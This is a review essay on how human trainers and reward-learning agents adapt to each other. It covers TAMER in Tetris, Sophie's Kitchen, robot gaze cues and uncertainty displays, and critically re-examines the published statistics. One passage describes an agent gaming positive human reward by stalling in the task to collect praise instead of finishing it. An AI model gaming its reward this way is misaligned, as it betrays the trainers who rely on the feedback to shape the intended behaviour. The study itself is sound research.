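# Co-adaptation between learning agents and human trainers

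## How a person trains an agent by reward, and where each adapts to the other

In interactive shaping, a person trains a computer agent by watching it act and sending it positive or negative signals while it learns. The agent might be a robot or a program that plays a game. The signal can be anything that software can turn into a number, such as a key press, a drag of the mouse or a spoken "yes" or "no". The name comes from the study of animal learning, where B. F. Skinner used "shaping" to mean rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour a trainer wants. The trainer doesn't need to know how to program or how to do the task, but must be able to judge how well it is done.

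Trainers react to the agent as they watch it learn. A trainer who sees progress may give more feedback, or start to expect more before giving any. A trainer who feels ignored may try something else, or stop. The agent then learns from the changed feedback and behaves differently, and the trainer reacts again. Researchers call this loop co-adaptation.

### The interactive shaping problem and TAMER

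In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe an agent that passes through a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action a in each one. A trainer who understands some measure of performance watches the agent and occasionally sends a positive or negative signal h that correlates with their assessment of what it has just done. The agent has to learn the best policy it can from this information alone, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

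The agent has no access to the performance measure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what happens at each step, and the agent learns to maximize its total score. Knox and Stone remove this function, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, had already proposed an answer. A TAMER agent is designed on the assumption that the trainer has a feedback function H(s,a), which gives the feedback they would send for action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate of this function, Ĥ(s,a), from the signals it receives. It then takes the greedy action, the one with the highest predicted feedback.

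Their main test was Tetris, which later experiments on co-adaptation also use. Pieces of different shapes fall down a grid ten squares wide and twenty high, and the player tries to fill complete rows, which then vanish. The game ends when the stack reaches the top. The agent's action is to choose where a piece comes to rest, so it acts less than once a second, and the trainer can judge the last placement while the next piece is falling. The program describes each placement by its effects on the board, such as how it changes the height of the columns and how many covered holes it leaves. Ĥ is a weighted sum of those effects.

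This example of one step uses invented numbers and only two of the effects. Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The agent drops a piece that leaves two new holes and raises the tallest column by one row. Ĥ predicted 0 because both weights were zero. The trainer presses the negative key, so h = −1 and the error is −1. Each weight changes by step size × error × effect, so the weight on holes becomes −0.2 and the weight on height becomes −0.1. The agent then compares two placements for the next piece. One leaves no hole but adds a row to the tallest column, and Ĥ predicts −0.1 for it. The other leaves one hole and adds no height, and Ĥ predicts −0.2. The agent chooses the first because its prediction is higher.

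Suppose the trainer dislikes that choice too, and punishes it with −1 each time it comes up. After two punishments the prediction for it falls to about −0.27, and the agent switches to the other placement. Because punishment leads the agent to try other actions, Knox and Stone could mostly do without the random experimentation that reinforcement learning normally needs.

TAMER agents are myopic, meaning that they consider only the reward for the present action. This would be a defect in ordinary reinforcement learning, but Knox and Stone argue that the human trainer has already looked ahead. Someone who punishes a hole in Tetris does so because of the rows it will block ten pieces later. The signal therefore already reflects the trainer's long-term judgement, and the agent doesn't need to add up future signals.

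In the experiment, nine people each trained an agent after two practice runs. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows. One of the better autonomous learners needed 120 games to reach 50 rows. Other autonomous learners ended far higher after thousands of games, one of them above half a million rows. A successor with a deep neural network, *Deep TAMER* (2017), learned the video game Bowling from nine trainers, and after 15 minutes every agent scored at least as well as the person who had trained it.

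### A fixed reward function and a changing trainer

A coded reward function responds at every step and returns the same number for the same event throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that people are different, and called the trainer's feedback function, H, a moving target. In 2008 they stated this as a finding from earlier work, but a year later they described it more cautiously, as a conjecture they had not tested. They used a learning method that updates a little with every signal, so that the agent's estimate, Ĥ, could follow changes in H. This method adjusts to the changes but does not explain what causes them.

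The cause of a change in reward matters because the agent may be part of it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the reward or similar guidance changes during training. Interactive human feedback is the only one in which an outside trainer supplies the change.

A little notation helps. Let z be the trainer state, which covers whatever in the trainer affects the next signal: attention, patience, beliefs about the agent, and the current standard, meaning the level of behaviour at which feedback turns from negative to positive. Let d be what the agent displays, which includes its actions and anything else the trainer can see, such as where a robot is looking. Then

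hₜ = H(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ) + εₜ

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, dₜ, t)

The feedback h at time t depends on the state, the action, the trainer state z and a random error ε. The trainer state then changes, partly in response to the display d and partly just over time. The agent uses h to update its policy, which determines much of the next display. Co-adaptation requires both that the feedback change the agent's behaviour and that this behaviour change the trainer state.

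TAMER's H(s,a) omits z, though the argument for myopia implicitly relies on it. Knox, Glass and colleagues point out in *How humans teach agents* that a trainer's judgement of an action includes an expectation about how the agent will behave afterwards. That expectation can be wrong, and it will probably improve as the trainer watches the agent. For example, a placement that looks reckless from a beginner can look fine from an agent that usually fixes the problems it creates.

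The trainer state acts on feedback through three channels:

- How much feedback comes. A TAMER agent makes no update when h is zero, since a silent trainer may be distracted or may be satisfied and gone. So z decides which actions become training examples at all. In the Tetris experiment the total amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then plummeted, although the games went on lasting about as long. Most trainers had quit by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think the agent could get any better.
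- What the feedback is aimed at. A number arrives without an address. In Mountain Car, another of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car acts roughly every 150 milliseconds, far too fast for anyone to comment on single actions, so the algorithm spreads the credit over actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds old. It can only look backwards. If the trainer pressed the key to encourage the next move, the program credits the signal to an earlier one.
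- The sign and size of the feedback. The same action can earn praise from a trainer who expects little and a rebuke from the same trainer later on. Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback when it varies with how the agent has been behaving.

Researchers have measured the amount of feedback people give far more often than its correctness or timing. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records on robots that learn from people and kept 20. Their criteria included using real human participants and measuring both the person's effect on the robot and the robot's effect on the person. Eight of the 20 studies counted the signals people gave, two checked whether the feedback was correct, and one looked at its timing.

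### What does not count as co-adaptation

Much feedback is inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the agent. A slip of the trainer's finger adds to ε. Fatigue changes z, but it would have done so in much the same way whatever the agent displayed. Boredom is harder to classify, since a dull agent may cause it. To find out whether the agent is the cause, an experimenter has to vary only what the agent displays and see whether the feedback changes, not just watch one trainer's scores drift over an afternoon.

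*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses a person's real-time feedback to train a model of that person, which takes over the scoring when the person leaves. Ji and Chen distinguish two problems with human feedback. People's expectations shift, so in a search task they may reward wandering early on and penalise it later. People are also unreliable, through fatigue, lapses of attention and noise. To look for the shift, Ji and Chen plotted one person's scores against the behaviour scored, using recordings from a study of 50 people. Very similar behaviour got widely differing scores, though less obviously in Bowling than in two longer games. They take this as support for changing expectations.

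The plots are weaker support than claimed, because a tired or careless evaluator would also score similar behaviour differently. They show that H(s,a) alone does not explain the scores, but not whether z changed because of the agent, because time passed, or hardly at all.

Co-adaptation also excludes cases where only one side adapts, such as an agent learning from a trainer who never changes or a person getting used to a machine with fixed behaviour, because these have no loop. Researchers do not keep to this distinction very well. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 and found that writers use "co-" sometimes for "collaborative" and sometimes for "mutual", and often use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. Of 77 papers, 26 used "mutual adaptation", 19 "co-adaptation", 17 "co-learning", 13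 "mutual learning" and 9 "co-evolution", and some used more than one of these terms.

Some of the work under these labels was one-sided. For example, Kumar and colleagues class a prosthetic hand that learned to recognise its wearer's muscle signals as adaptation by the device alone. They count 69 papers as describing adaptation in both directions, but the total in that classification is 82 papers instead of 77, so the proportions are approximate.

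Usage has not settled since. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "co-learning" for people and agents learning from each other, which is close to the loop described above. *EAU* (2026) uses "co-evolution", explained as a kind of "asymmetric co-adaptation", for a system in which no person adapts and one program trains while another rewrites its simulated users.

### Sophie's Kitchen

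The other recurring testbed in this research is a video game from the MIT Media Lab, which researchers used to make the first detailed observations of trainers adjusting to a learner. In the game, a simulated robot named Sophie has to learn to bake a cake. Her kitchen holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, spread between a shelf, a table and an oven. She can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, and use one thing on another. The recipe is to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states. Some are disasters, such as eggs in the oven, after which the agent loses a point and goes back to the start.

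The trainer can drag the mouse up or down at any moment to send a reward between −1 and 1. Sophie learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. Unlike a TAMER agent, Sophie therefore takes future rewards into account, multiplying a reward n steps away by 0.75ⁿ.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports on 18 people who trained an agent named Sophie. All but one succeeded, and according to the project's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, their strategies greatly affected how long training took. A software error cut four sessions short, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

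The trainers could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions described these object rewards as feedback, so they should have gone to whatever Sophie had just handled, but for eight trainers fewer than half of them did. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at a clearer case. When Sophie faces the shelf and the bowl on it is still empty, she has done nothing with the bowl that deserves praise, so a reward on the bowl can only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such rewards to the empty bowl or the empty tray. They were using a feedback channel to give guidance, which is a message sent before an action to point the agent towards it. Neither Q-learning nor TAMER has a way to treat a reward as guidance.

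They also rewarded more than they punished, with 69.8% of rewards positive on average. Most trainers already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement doesn't seem to explain this. Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may have wanted to encourage her, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it and seemed to be ignoring them. Only the second would be co-adaptation, and we can't tell from the study which is right.

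The bias toward positive reward matters more for some agents than for others. An agent that adds up future reward may collect more by staying in the kitchen and being praised than by finishing the cake, because the praise stops when the task ends. Knox and Stone (2014) found this kind of problem in tasks that end, and reduced it by making the tasks continue indefinitely.

The clearest signs that trainers change with the learner are the changes in their habits over a session. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall, and for many trainers it approached or passed one. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie gave no immediate sign of this. Many trainers also tried object rewards early and later dropped them because they didn't seem to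 work. They were right, since the program recorded which object they clicked on but didn't use it.

The rate of feedback rose with Sophie but collapsed after the third game of Tetris. Both patterns could depend on whether trainers believe another signal will make a difference, which Sophie's trainers came to believe and the Tetris trainers came to doubt. This is an explanation after the fact, and the two experiments also differ in their tasks, in how people sent signals, and in what the learner was doing.

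Every trainer in the Sophie study also used the same version of the agent. Even with the interviews, the study therefore can't separate responses to Sophie from growing ease with the mouse, or from the effect of having more to comment on as she improved. The abandoned object rewards are the most convincing evidence of a response to Sophie, because there the trainers discovered a real property of the program. Testing the other changes in trainers' behavior required varying what Sophie displayed while keeping the task the same. Thomaz and colleagues were already building a second version of the game to do this, in which Sophie glances between the objects she might use before she picks one.

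## Gaze, hesitation and what trainers infer from them

Teachers watch for signs of how a lesson is going. A pupil who stops and looks from one tool to another probably doesn't know which to use, and a good teacher helps at that moment. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed that learning agents give signals of this kind. They took gesture, gaze and hesitation from research on early child development. They called the general aim transparency, meaning that the learner communicates the state of its internal process. A later version of Sophie's Kitchen used gaze and hesitation.

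Such a cue changes what the agent learns only through several steps. The display must depend on something inside the agent, such as how close its options are in value. The trainer must notice the display and draw a conclusion from it, which becomes part of the trainer state z. The trainer must then send a different signal because of that conclusion, and the agent's learning rule must be able to use the signal. Because the trainer sees only the agent's behaviour, a wrong conclusion can change the signal as easily as a right one. Most experiments on these cues measured only one or two of these steps.

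### Sophie's gaze

Sophie's first trainers could give guidance only by misusing the reward channel, so the researchers added a separate channel for guidance. The trainer right-clicks an object, a yellow square appears around it, and Sophie chooses among the actions that involve that object. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later journal article on the project, reports that Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task when trainers could send guidance as well as rewards.

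Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the earlier paper, describes how Sophie's gaze works. Before each action, the program goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the estimated long-run value, Q, of every action available in the current state, and keeps those whose values lie within a margin β of the highest.
2. For each action it has kept, Sophie looks for one second at the object that the action would use. Actions without an object add no look.
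3. If the trainer has clicked on an object, the program picks at random among the actions that involve it. Otherwise it picks at random in a way that favours actions with higher values.
4. Sophie acts, pauses briefly so that the trainer can send a reward, and updates the value of the action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.05 and Sophie is facing the shelf. Picking up the bowl has a value of 0.31, picking up the tray 0.29, and turning left 0.10. The program keeps the first two, so Sophie looks at the bowl and then the tray, for a second each. If the trainer clicks on the bowl, she picks it up. Once training has raised the bowl's value to 0.50, she looks only at the bowl and acts a second sooner. More looking therefore means more uncertainty, and a trainer can watch Sophie speed up as she learns.

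The gaze tracks ties between estimated values, which isn't quite the same as tracking uncertainty. Early in training, values tie because Sophie has tried very little. Later they may tie because two actions are equally good, for example if it makes no difference whether the flour or the eggs go in first. Sophie would glance between the flour and the eggs in both cases, and a trainer who read the later glances as ignorance would be wrong. The gaze is also a fixed routine that Sophie's learning rule never adjusts to attract more help, which matters for whether it could be called manipulative.

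Thomaz put the game on the web and collected data from more than 75 players. To test the gaze, she compared players who had an ordinary Sophie with players whose Sophie glanced around. Both groups could send rewards and guidance. The degrees of freedom in her tests imply 53 players in this comparison. Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from, so Thomaz called uncertainty low when three or fewer were about equal and high when three or more were. Players gave 79% of their guidance at low uncertainty with the gaze, compared with 85% without it, and 48% at high uncertainty, compared with 36%. She concluded that players who saw the gaze gave more guidance when Sophie needed it and less when she didn't.

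The shares add up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three candidate actions count in both classes. It is possible to work backwards from the published figures and separate them:

| Actions rated about equally | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

The shift is in the direction Thomaz predicted. But even with gaze, players gave about half of their guidance when Sophie had only one or two candidates, when it was least useful. Half of the 12-point rise at "high" uncertainty comes from the middle row, which Thomaz also counts as low uncertainty.

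The statistical evidence is modest. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p = .015 for the fall and p = .027 for the rise. Two-tailed tests would double these to .03 and about .054, putting the second just above the usual threshold of .05. Both results also depend on the middle row, so they aren't independent evidence.

A bigger problem is that the gaze gave players time as well as information. The ordinary Sophie waited equally long before every action, but the glancing Sophie waited longer when more actions were tied. Thomaz describes this delay as both soliciting guidance and providing the opportunity for it. A player who ignored Sophie's eyes completely and had a 20% chance of clicking on something in any given second would have a 20% chance of clicking while she looked at one object for one second. If she looked at five objects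 for one second each, the chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. More of this player's guidance would therefore come at uncertain moments, even if the player inferred nothing about Sophie.

An experimenter could separate the effect of Sophie's gaze from that of her pauses by keeping the pauses but having her look at the floor, or by fitting all her glances into a fixed time. Thomaz's comparison included neither condition. It also doesn't show how many uncertain moments each player saw. The glances slow the game down, and players who gave up early would have spent more of their session with an inexperienced Sophie. That would also raise the share of guidance given at high uncertainty.

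Thomaz also did not report whether the gaze helped Sophie learn. MacQuarrie's summary of the journal article gives only the effect on guidance. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) later wrote in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that the gaze led people to give more informative rewards and so sped up learning, but Thomaz measured a change in guidance, not in rewards. It is plausible that the gaze improved learning, since the guidance channel itself made training much shorter. However, that experiment compared training with and without the channel, so it gives little evidence of how much the timing of guidance matters.

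### Robots that look back at the person

Thomaz's thesis includes a second experiment, with a physical robot called Leonardo that has more than twenty motors in its face. Each of 21 participants used speech and pointing, instead of rewards, to teach Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons, check that it knew them, and then get it to switch them all on. Leonardo sometimes missed a pointing gesture or misheard a phrase, so participants had mistakes to catch.

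For half the participants, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes, looked back at them afterwards, and shrugged when it didn't understand an instruction. For the other half, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point at a button, and it nodded or shook its head only when asked a direct question. Thomaz discarded three videos, which left nine people in each group.

Participants who saw the cues finished in 105 seconds on average, against 176 seconds for the others, but with groups this small the difference was not significant (p = .082). They also checked what Leonardo had learned significantly less often, asking it to point to a named button 1.4 times on average, against 6.9 times for those without the cues (p = .015). They had less need to ask because they could see which button it was looking at.

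The videos also show people adapting their teaching to the robot's gaze. They tended to hold a pointing gesture until Leonardo looked at the right button, and dropped it when Leonardo looked back at them. Sometimes, when a person wanted to name the blue button but Leonardo kept staring at the red one, the person would quickly point to the red button and teach its name instead.

In Thomaz's most striking result, sessions with at least two errors took an average of 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without (p = .008). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published averages imply only six such sessions with the cues and four without. The cues were also supposed to affect errors, so grouping sessions by their number of errors may compare different kinds of session. In sessions with one error or none, people were slightly slower with the cues (90 seconds against 82). Thomaz notes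 that without gaze to pace them, people named the buttons at normal human speed, which worked as long as Leonardo kept up. The cues may therefore slow people slightly when all goes well and save a lot of time when something goes wrong. Because all the cues were switched on or off together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of gaze.

Thomaz and Cakmak (2009), in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, tested gaze more or less on its own. Junior, a robot about ten inches high, learned what happened when it poked or grasped an object. Fourteen people chose which of five objects to put in front of it, and where. If an object was too far off centre, Junior couldn't act. For half the participants, it then raised its head towards them and lowered it again. The experimenters told nobody about this behaviour.

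People who saw the gaze took 11.69 seconds longer than usual to fix such an error, and people who didn't see it took 13.57 seconds longer. The difference became significant only after Thomaz and Cakmak removed one person from the gaze group as an outlier, which lowered that group's average to 5.93 seconds. The degrees of freedom suggest that they counted each error as a separate data point, and that this person accounted for 23 of the 97 errors.

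People's behavior when they were stuck is better evidence. The group without the gaze sat and waited because they couldn't tell whether Junior was about to move. Two of them had to stop and ask the experimenter for help, which nobody in the gaze group did.

None of the participants who saw the gaze could say exactly what triggered it. They thought that Junior was confused or couldn't see the object, so they moved the object, which was the right response. Evidently, trainers can respond usefully to a cue with only a vague understanding of the learner, if the obvious response happens to be correct.

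### When people misread the cue

Junior only had to show that something was wrong, whereas Simon, the robot in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), was meant to convey a specific question. Simon had to learn four patterns, each made of two paper shapes, such as a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one. Its program kept all the rules that tied for the best fit to the examples so far, then searched for a new example on which those rules disagreed most, so that the answer would rule out as many of them as possible. Researchers call this active learning because the learner chooses what to ask about.

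Simon couldn't speak, so it asked questions with gestures. It pointed at the top or bottom shape on the table, looked towards one of six groups of shapes, and lit up its ears in a colour. If it pointed at the bottom shape, looked at the small circles and lit its ears red, that meant "Can we put the small red circle here?"

Chao and colleagues ran a pilot with nine people, seven of whom saw the gestures. Only two of the seven worked out that these were questions about particular shapes. The others came up with different readings, for example that red ears meant Simon was angry, or that it was pointing at a shape because the shape was relevant. The results by group were:

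| What people saw | People | Average accuracy of what Simon learned | Average teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, understood as questions | 2 | 93.75% | 20.33 minutes |
| No gestures | 2 | 79.52% | 24.56 minutes |
| Gestures, misread | 5 | 70.76% | 31.94 minutes |

Almost 30% of the examples from people who misread the gestures taught Simon nothing new, compared with about 16% from people who saw no gestures. Chao and colleagues suggest that people who saw no gestures realised they would have to be systematic, while those who misread them assumed that Simon was keeping track for itself. This explanation is tentative, because the pilot had only nine people and Chao and colleagues say that none of the differences is statistically significant. People also weren't assigned to understand or misread the gestures, so better teachers may simply have been better at reading them. Still, the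 explanation is a plausible account of how a cue could do harm.

Even the two people who understood Simon reacted in ways that had little to do with what it needed to learn. One answered all of its questions and stopped keeping track of the lesson himself. The other thought the questions were inefficient and wanted to "disobey" them, but said he sometimes gave in out of "pity". The trainer's state includes sympathy as well as belief, and sympathy can change the teaching without making the trainer better informed.

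Huang and colleagues tried a simpler message. Participants taught by demonstration, sorting objects into three bins, and the learner indicated which bin it expected the person to choose. The program kept a probability for each possible sorting rule. When the person picked up an object, the program added up the probabilities of the rules that assigned it to each bin, and the learner moved or looked towards the most likely bin. Its speed was the maximum speed times that bin's probability, so a learner that was 90% sure would move at 90% of full speed, and an unsure one would visibly hesitate.

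The correct rule had two parts. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin that matched their shape. In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner, first without the cue and then with it. The learner moved towards its guess and also stated it in words. There were three versions of the learner, with different results:

- One began with no bias towards any rule. The cue made no difference to how well it learned, but people judged more accurately what it had learned.
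- One began strongly biased towards the nearest bin. With the cue, people showed it more objects from the outer ring, and it ended up more accurate.
- One had no way to represent shape, so it could never learn the second part of the rule. People gave it more outer-ring objects and more examples overall before giving up. Its accuracy fell, but they had a better idea of its limits.

So the cue changed how people taught, but the gains in their judgements and the gains in learning occurred with different learners. Huang and colleagues report significantly better judgements of the unbiased learner and the one without shape, while only the biased learner learned significantly better.

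They then repeated the biased case in person, with 17 students and a PR2 robot that showed its guess only by turning its head. No one explained the gaze to the students. Nine realised that it had to do with the robot's guess about the sorting rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to acknowledge them. The gaze led to more outer-ring examples and a more accurate robot among the nine who understood it, but changed neither among the eight who misread it.

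Everyone taught without the gaze first, so some of the improvement could be practice. The eight who misread the gaze had the same practice and didn't improve, which counts against that explanation, although they might have been less attentive in general. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effects are stronger when people know what to expect. That seems likely, but their evidence is a comparison of the PR2 with the online learner, which spelled out its guess. They did not test a group of students given an explanation of the gaze, and suggest this as a next step.

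Even an accurate display of a robot's internal state isn't much use if people can't see it change. The robot's hesitation was supposed to show how confident it was, but almost none of the students noticed that its head moved at different speeds. Thomaz ran into a similar problem with Leonardo's face, which looked average nearly all the time when it expressed the robot's internal state continuously. She switched to full expressions that lasted two or three seconds.

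People may also read the same cue differently in a robot than in a person. *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots*, a Neuroscience News article, describes a study in which children assumed that a person who looked at an object liked it, but did not assume this of a humanoid robot. The children were judging a preference, so the result may not apply to adults who are teaching a task.

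Some displays affect what people think of the learner as a whole. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, Aliasghari and colleagues asked 167 people online to assume they had taught a robot a physical task, then judge it as it practised. They varied where the robot looked, how fast its arm moved and how it paused. These changes systematically affected how people rated qualities such as its confidence and eagerness to learn, so a designer can make a robot look more confident or eager without changing what it has learned. No one actually trained the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether these beliefs would change anyone's feedback.

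### What people believe about the learner

Besides reading cues, trainers form beliefs from the agent's ordinary behaviour and bring assumptions about how learning works. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer when they can watch an agent learn but can't intervene. They wanted to avoid the effect that people's expectations about their own signals have in live training, both on how they teach and on what the agent then does.

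In one study, nine people talked aloud while watching a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake. In a second, 34 people watched a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed medicine across a table, each at three stages of learning. Their comments fell into four themes: the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

Observers were good at judging how much the robots had learned. Their estimates rose as training went on, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm later. They explained the learning in human terms, though, describing robots that remembered, reasoned and planned. One observer in the first study thought the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in its reward concerned safety. Participants in the second study had read an introduction to reinforcement learning, yet only 8 of their 1,105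 statements explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning.

The questions probably encouraged people to talk about the agent as if it had a mind, because they were hard to answer any other way. The first study asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the second asked what goals and knowledge the robot had. Even so, beliefs about the agent's mind could matter a lot in training. A trainer who thinks the agent is being careful might reward a detour that it took by chance, and so teach it to take detours.

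Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, studied trainers' beliefs by comparing how well they taught different kinds of learner. If people teach one kind better than another, that kind is presumably closer to what they expect. The researchers recruited 791 people online to train cartoon dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door and had to learn to walk home from every tile, so the trainer first had to get it to move left, away from the door, and then teach it to come back.

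The dogs looked alike but learned in six different ways. Four used Q-learning and differed in how much weight they gave future rewards. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher who knew exactly how each Q-learner worked could train all of them equally fast, and in their simulations this took 11 steps on average. People succeeded with about half of the dogs that ignored future rewards, but with fewer than a quarter of those that discounted the future least. When they succeeded, they took at least 20 steps on average.

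This fits the case for myopic agents like TAMER, but myopia alone didn't make a dog easy to train. The two remaining kinds of dog also ignored future rewards, and people succeeded with only 26% to 33% of them, probably because these dogs were slow to change their behaviour. The Q-learners gave the latest signal a weight of 0.9, while the other two kinds kept the sum or the average of all signals received. Suppose a dog gets +1 three times for going left from a tile, and then −1. The myopic Q-learner's value for going left drops from 0.999 to about −0.8, and the dog turns round. The summing dog's value drops from 3 to 2, and it carries on. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond strongly to the latest signal.

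The experiment also tested a direct form of transparency. All participants could see the dog's current values and planned actions in a "brain scanner" above the tiles. About half could also see, as they moved the reward slider, how their signal would change those values before they sent it. This preview had no significant effect on how often they succeeded, though it slightly reduced the number of steps they needed when they did. A learner that behaved as people expected helped them much more than better information about one that didn't. This may limit how much any display can help, whether it is a glance or a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty.

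Trainers also differ when they all see the same thing. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which the player finds three cards that fit together under certain rules. The robot followed a script, so everyone saw the same mistakes, and participants knew it wouldn't learn during the session. Some of its wrong answers contained two of the three correct cards, while others contained few or none but came close to satisfying the rules.

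Nine people based their scores only on the number of correct cards, seven only on how closely the selection followed the rules, and twenty on both. Georgiou and colleagues trained a program in simulation on scores extrapolated from each person's strategy. It learned the game significantly better from some strategies than from others, though all are reasonable ways to give partial credit. People who knew more about machine learning had no significant advantage.

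## Showing trainers the agent's uncertainty or its score

A labelled graph can show a trainer how unsure the agent is or how well it is playing, and it is harder to misread than a turn of the head or a pair of red ears. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, added both kinds of graph to TAMER, expecting trainers to stay longer, give more feedback and end up with better agents. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, returned to the same experiment and tried to explain why the uncertainty graph seemed to produce worse agents.

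### Two graphs above a Tetris board

Seventy people signed up online to train an agent to play Tetris. Li and colleagues removed 19 who never started or who came back under the wrong ID, leaving 51. For seven days, they could train the agent as often as they liked, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it, and pressing several times for a stronger signal. They could also change how fast the pieces fell. Sixteen saw only the game, 19 also saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, and 16 also saw a graph of its score. Li and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random and explained the graphs in the instructions.

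All three groups trained the same learning algorithm, which had no access to either number. A graph could therefore affect the agent only by changing what the trainer did.

The score graph had one bar per game, showing how many rows the agent cleared. The uncertainty graph had one bar per piece, and its height was

U(s) = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here s is the current state, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are its distances to the three most similar states in which the agent has already received feedback. The program describes each state by a list of 46 numbers, such as the column heights and the number of holes, and measures the straight-line distance between two lists. The bar is tall when these distances are large, meaning that the board is unfamiliar to the agent.

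Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 10. The bar stands at 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.8. When the trainer presses a key, the current state receives feedback, so it becomes its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0. The other two distances are now 2 and 4, and the bar drops to 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2.

The measured uncertainty drops to 1.2 whichever key the trainer pressed. The formula measures how much of the game the feedback has covered and ignores whether the feedback was right or even consistent. If a trainer praised a placement and later punished the same placement on an identical board, it would be unclear whether the placement was good, but the uncertainty bar would still be low. Li and colleagues knew the measure was crude, but they chose it because they expected it to bring in as much feedback as possible, and they hoped people would direct that feedback to unfamiliar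 boards.

### What the trainers did

Li and colleagues reported time, pieces and key presses as percentage increases over the control group. The table shows these as multiples of the control group's values, and the fourth row is the third row divided by the second.

| | No graph | Uncertainty graph | Score graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 3.74 | 6.65 |
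| Key presses | 1 | 4.90 | 2.65 |
| Key presses per piece | 1 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Final score (rows per game) | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

People with the score graph let the agent play for much longer than people with no graph, but pressed a key less than half as often per piece. People with the uncertainty graph pressed more often per piece and kept pressing long after the others had slowed down. Everyone with no graph had stopped training by piece 2,800.

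The graph's design may explain some of the score group's extra play. A trainer who wanted to see a finished bar had to wait for the game to end, and a game of 1,241.8 rows lasts about 3,100 pieces, since a row has ten squares and a piece has four. Judging by the averages, these trainers also ran the game at about twice the control group's speed.

Li and colleagues again used one-tailed tests. The score graph gave p < .02 for time, p < .01 for pieces and p = .034 for presses. The uncertainty graph gave .05, .076 and .016 for the same measures. If these values are doubled, as in a two-tailed test, the score graph still has a significant effect on time and pieces, but the uncertainty graph has one only on presses. This is fair evidence that the score graph kept people watching for longer and that the uncertainty graph led them to press more. The published t values can't be used to check these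 results because they look like significance thresholds rather than the test results themselves. For example, t(19) = 1.73 appears next to both p = .076 and p = .016.

### Whether the agents played any better

Li and colleagues scored the agents by saving each one's policy every 200 pieces and running it for 20 games without a trainer. All three groups' agents played far better than the first TAMER agents, which had a less detailed description of the board.

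Neither graph made a significant difference to the final score. Compared with the control group, the p-values were .27 for the score graph and .24 for the uncertainty graph, and these too are one-tailed. The second is especially generous, because Li and colleagues had predicted that the uncertainty graph would help, but that group scored lower than the control group. Both effects remain very uncertain. The p-values imply a rough 95% range of about 700 fewer rows to 1,300 more for the score graph, and about 1,100 fewer to 500 more for the uncertainty graph.

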